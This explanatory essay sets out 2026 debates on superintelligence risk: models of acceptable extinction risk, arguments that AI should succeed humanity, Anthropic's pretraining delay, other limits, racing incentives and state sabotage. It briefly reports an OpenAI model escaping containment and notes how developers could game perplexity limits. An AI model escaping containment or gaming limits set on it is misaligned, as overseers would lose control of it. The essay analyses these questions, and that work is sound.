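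Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks, which is a reason not to let a few elderly executives choose the launch date.

In Jones's model, putting more weight on the future pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth, but the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate. It rises that high because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and he counts the extra people. When he instead fixes the number of births per year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both versions treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes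 that many people disagree, and those people should accept less risk than his model allows.

### Could safer AI deliver the same gains?

David Wood, who writes about the future of technology, argues that AI without its most dangerous features could still deliver the economic and humanitarian benefits that people hope for. If he is right, a calculation should count only the benefits that superintelligence adds to those of safer AI. In Jones's first example, suppose safer AI could produce growth of 5 percent a year with no risk of extinction. The dangerous AI would then add only 5 percentage points of growth, and dividing by a risk of 1 percent gives 5 instead of 10. That is below 6, so nobody with an average American income should want to run it.

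Bostrom accepts this point about medicine. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, because most people could still expect to be alive. He doubts that weaker AI will reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. The same delays would probably affect a superintelligence's first cures, but his models assume that death rates fall as soon as it is launched.

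One of the most important unknowns in both calculations is therefore how much AI short of superintelligence can do for medicine. There is little reason to hurry to build a superintelligence if specialized tools can solve aging. But if only a superintelligence can, each year of delay could mean up to about 60 million avoidable deaths at present death rates, though nobody knows how many of those people it would have saved.

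### Machines as humanity's heirs

Jones and Bostrom both count human extinction as a complete loss, but a few thinkers take a different view if machines replace people. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and that this would not be oblivion. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he suggested that humanity might come to see intelligent machines as a "worthy successor". In the meantime, he expected people to live comfortably on taxes paid by robot companies. He saw little wrong with keeping even very intelligent robots in bondage, because their makers could design them to enjoy it.

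Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, welcomes the succession but objects to the bondage. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organization can decide for humanity as a whole.
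2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Power will therefore pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. Sutton hopes people will see these machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

This resembles the argument for a ban, since both predict that people will lose power to more capable machines. But even if the succession is inevitable, it could turn out badly, as Sutton agrees. Patel's main objection is that kinship is not enough. Most people wouldn't want to hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Whether successors deserve to inherit the world depends on what they value and how they treat others.

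Sutton answered that people have a poor record themselves and that most already have little say over governments or nuclear weapons. He also doubted that there are universal values to teach. Patel replied that parents teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first settling what morality is. Sutton suggested that change should be voluntary. This would rule out a launch that risked everyone's life without asking them, even if the successors were impressive.

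## Anthropic's delay of its next model, and limits set by governments

In his calculations, Bostrom imagines one decision-maker choosing one launch date. In 2026, several companies were building the most capable models, each setting its own schedule, and governments were only starting to intervene. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

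### What Anthropic delayed

Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of text. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had postponed this until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

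Anthropic continued much of its work during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research went on and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Customers kept access to every model they had, including two that Anthropic released on November 9.

Anthropic took other steps that may matter more. It was moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and had already moved dozens. It held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News,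 2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He also rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully people build it. That is a fair criticism of Jones's first model, in which the yearly risk never changes. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong.

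### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, which projects when AI will reach various levels of ability and how much a given limit would push those dates back. The projections vary widely, and the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

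A loss of two or three days is about 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay. The loss is so small because a training run is only one source of progress. During the delay, researchers can keep finding better methods and improving existing models through later stages of training. As an invented example, suppose a run would have taken 120 days, and the methods found during the delay make each day of training 30 percent more productive. The run then takes 92 days, so it finishes only 14 days late despite starting 42 days late. Dangerous capabilities may also be several models away, which leaves more time to catch up.

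In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this stock of unused progress an overhang. When a limit ends or a company breaks it, the company can apply everything it has learned in the meantime and return close to its original path. A thief or a rival could use the same discoveries sooner.

The 14-day wait should do more, provided that developers apply it to every new model until AI has taken over the research. It keeps the newest model out of the research that produces the next one, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones:

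| Wait before using each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Amodei wants the law to impose the longer wait on every frontier developer. Even that wait is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

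These estimates depend on a model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days means little. The ranking is more believable, since a limit that applies to every generation should have more effect than a single late start. The estimates also measure only when danger arrives, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was to have better protection in place before the model existed. Six weeks of security work would be well worth it if it prevented a theft.

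### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as making models more capable and so falls under the 14-day rule.

The same post notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay before November 30. In its October 26 filing to sell shares to the public, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The filing is some of the best evidence that the delay is real, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties, but it doesn't show what the company would have done otherwise. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining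 one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a false announcement this public.

Staff of METR, the evaluator that measured Anthropic's acceleration, now work inside the company and are better placed to check. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Zvi thinks AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

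### Other kinds of limit

Developers and governments tried several other limits in 2026, and each of them acts at a different point in a model's life.

| Limit | What it constrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release (Claude Mythos Preview, April) | Who outside the company can use the model | The company's own use of it, and training its successor |
| Pause in training (OpenAI, September) | Training and testing the most capable models | Selling existing models, and restarting when the company chooses |
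| Government order (US Commerce Department, June) | Offering a finished model | Training the next one |
| Duties to publish and report (California and New York) | Secrecy about safety plans and serious incidents | How capable a model may be and how fast a developer builds it |
| EU AI Act | Selling general-purpose models in Europe without meeting the law's duties | Possibly research and testing before a model is on the market |

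Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so that they would have a head start on securing their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

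OpenAI's pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and followed a failure to contain a model. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that models in frontier training now have no live access to the internet, and that staff must pass a review before they start using a new model. These changes may last longer than the effect of the pause.

The Commerce Department went further than either company on June 12, when it used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on July 1. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result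 is still a licensing system. The episode shows that a government can act within days. But in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so developers could not know what would get a model blocked. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block both releases and internal training, under a defined procedure that rules out secretive decisions.

California and New York mostly require developers to disclose information. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in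 annual revenue, for whom such a fine is small. Zvi also suspects that developers could easily game published assessments, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California while keeping a separate policy of its own.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after incidents during tests of their models. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so would not cover such tests. If they are right, the strongest of these laws would not apply while only the developer has the model.

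Two proposals are meant for that period. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but show how a company could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

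### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and give each outcome an invented score. A's score comes first in each cell.

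| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both would rather slow down together than race. If A expects B to slow down, A does best by slowing down too, and gets 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to race, A should race as well, and get 2 instead of 0. Let *q* be the probability that B slows down. Slowing down gives A an average of 4*q*, and racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Slowing down is better only if

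$$4q>q+2$$

which means that *q* must be above two-thirds. Two developers who both want to slow down may therefore race because neither trusts the other enough. Reliable inspections could solve the problem by raising *q*, without punishing anyone.

The problem is harder if racing alone is the best outcome. If it earns 5 points instead of 3, racing is better whatever B does. A promise then doesn't help, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. A penalty can still work. If a developer loses 3 points for racing, it gets 2 by racing and 4 by slowing down when its rival slows down, and −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down when its rival races. Slowing down is then always better, so Amodei's wish to put the rules into law makes sense.

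Developers may also race because each trusts itself more than its rivals. In a discussion StanislavKrym opened, RogerDearnaley gives the example of a company that expects an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology quickly, but 60 percent if a rival does. By stopping alone, the company would lower the chance of a good outcome. This reasoning is sound for any one company with those beliefs, but if every company believes it is the most careful, they will all race, and most of them must be wrong.

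Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds everyone up.

A short delay may hurt a company less than it seems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence about the delay, since index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors did not panic.

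ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could also slow down for longer without falling behind. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Because they learn from American models and methods, they would also slow down somewhat if the American developers did. Limits on computing power or automated research would still shrink the American lead. Holding back releases might preserve it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

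### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also impose the penalty themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, could go as far as bombing the data centers. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

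The plan's main attraction is that it requires no trust or treaty. In the table, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing, just as a legal penalty does.

However, states can punish only what they detect. They would notice a nuclear attack, but satellites can't detect a better training method, and outsiders can't even confirm when Anthropic starts a training run. If a rival has only an even chance of detecting a race in time, a penalty of 3 averages only 1.5. In the harder version of the game, slowing down is then better only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to slow down too, so the two sides again need to trust each other.

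A government that is unsure how close its rival has come must also decide whether to attack. It may be too late to stop the rival if it waits, but an attack based on a wrong guess could start a war over an ordinary data center. Payne's simulated leaders seldom backed down when threatened, though real governments may be more cautious. Sabotage between states would also not stop two American companies from racing each other.

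### The proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, the day of Amodei's announcement, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

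Disclosure and independent checks could help with the trust problem in the first table, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to assume the worst. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and no agreement would mean much without them.

The main objection to a compact of principles is that it would give nobody a reason to obey it when breaking it is advantageous. None of its four subjects is a limit on speed or computing power, and Britain has announced no penalties. The compact also needs support from the United States and China, whose governments have shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since moved slightly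 closer, with the White House taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would not limit development, but it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on international agreement. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States would first pause its research to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The initial pause would be a real sacrifice, and the plan depends on American officials being able to tell a determined rival from a suspicious one.

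### Whether people should hand over decisions

Only days before, AI developers had been arguing in public about Burnham's principle that humans must keep control. On November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Wang, who by then led AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, each spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

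Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

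Amodei's distinction works well in clear cases. A driverless car makes life-and-death decisions, but the passenger chooses the destination and the public can ban the car. The distinction is less helpful when tasks accumulate. A government might let AI draft its budget, then choose its inspectors and then plan its defenses, and each of these could be described as a task. Democratic control would then depend on whether voters and officials could still understand the AI's work well enough to reject it, and whether they could manage without the AI if they did.

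Wang and Altman face the same difficulty, since their companies are also trying to build machines that decide better than people. As in the race table, each company might prefer that all of them keep people in charge, but fear falling behind if it alone did so. Zvi rejects the charge that Anthropic plans to hand over power, but adds that if people can't find an acceptable way to avoid a handover, perhaps they should not build such machines.
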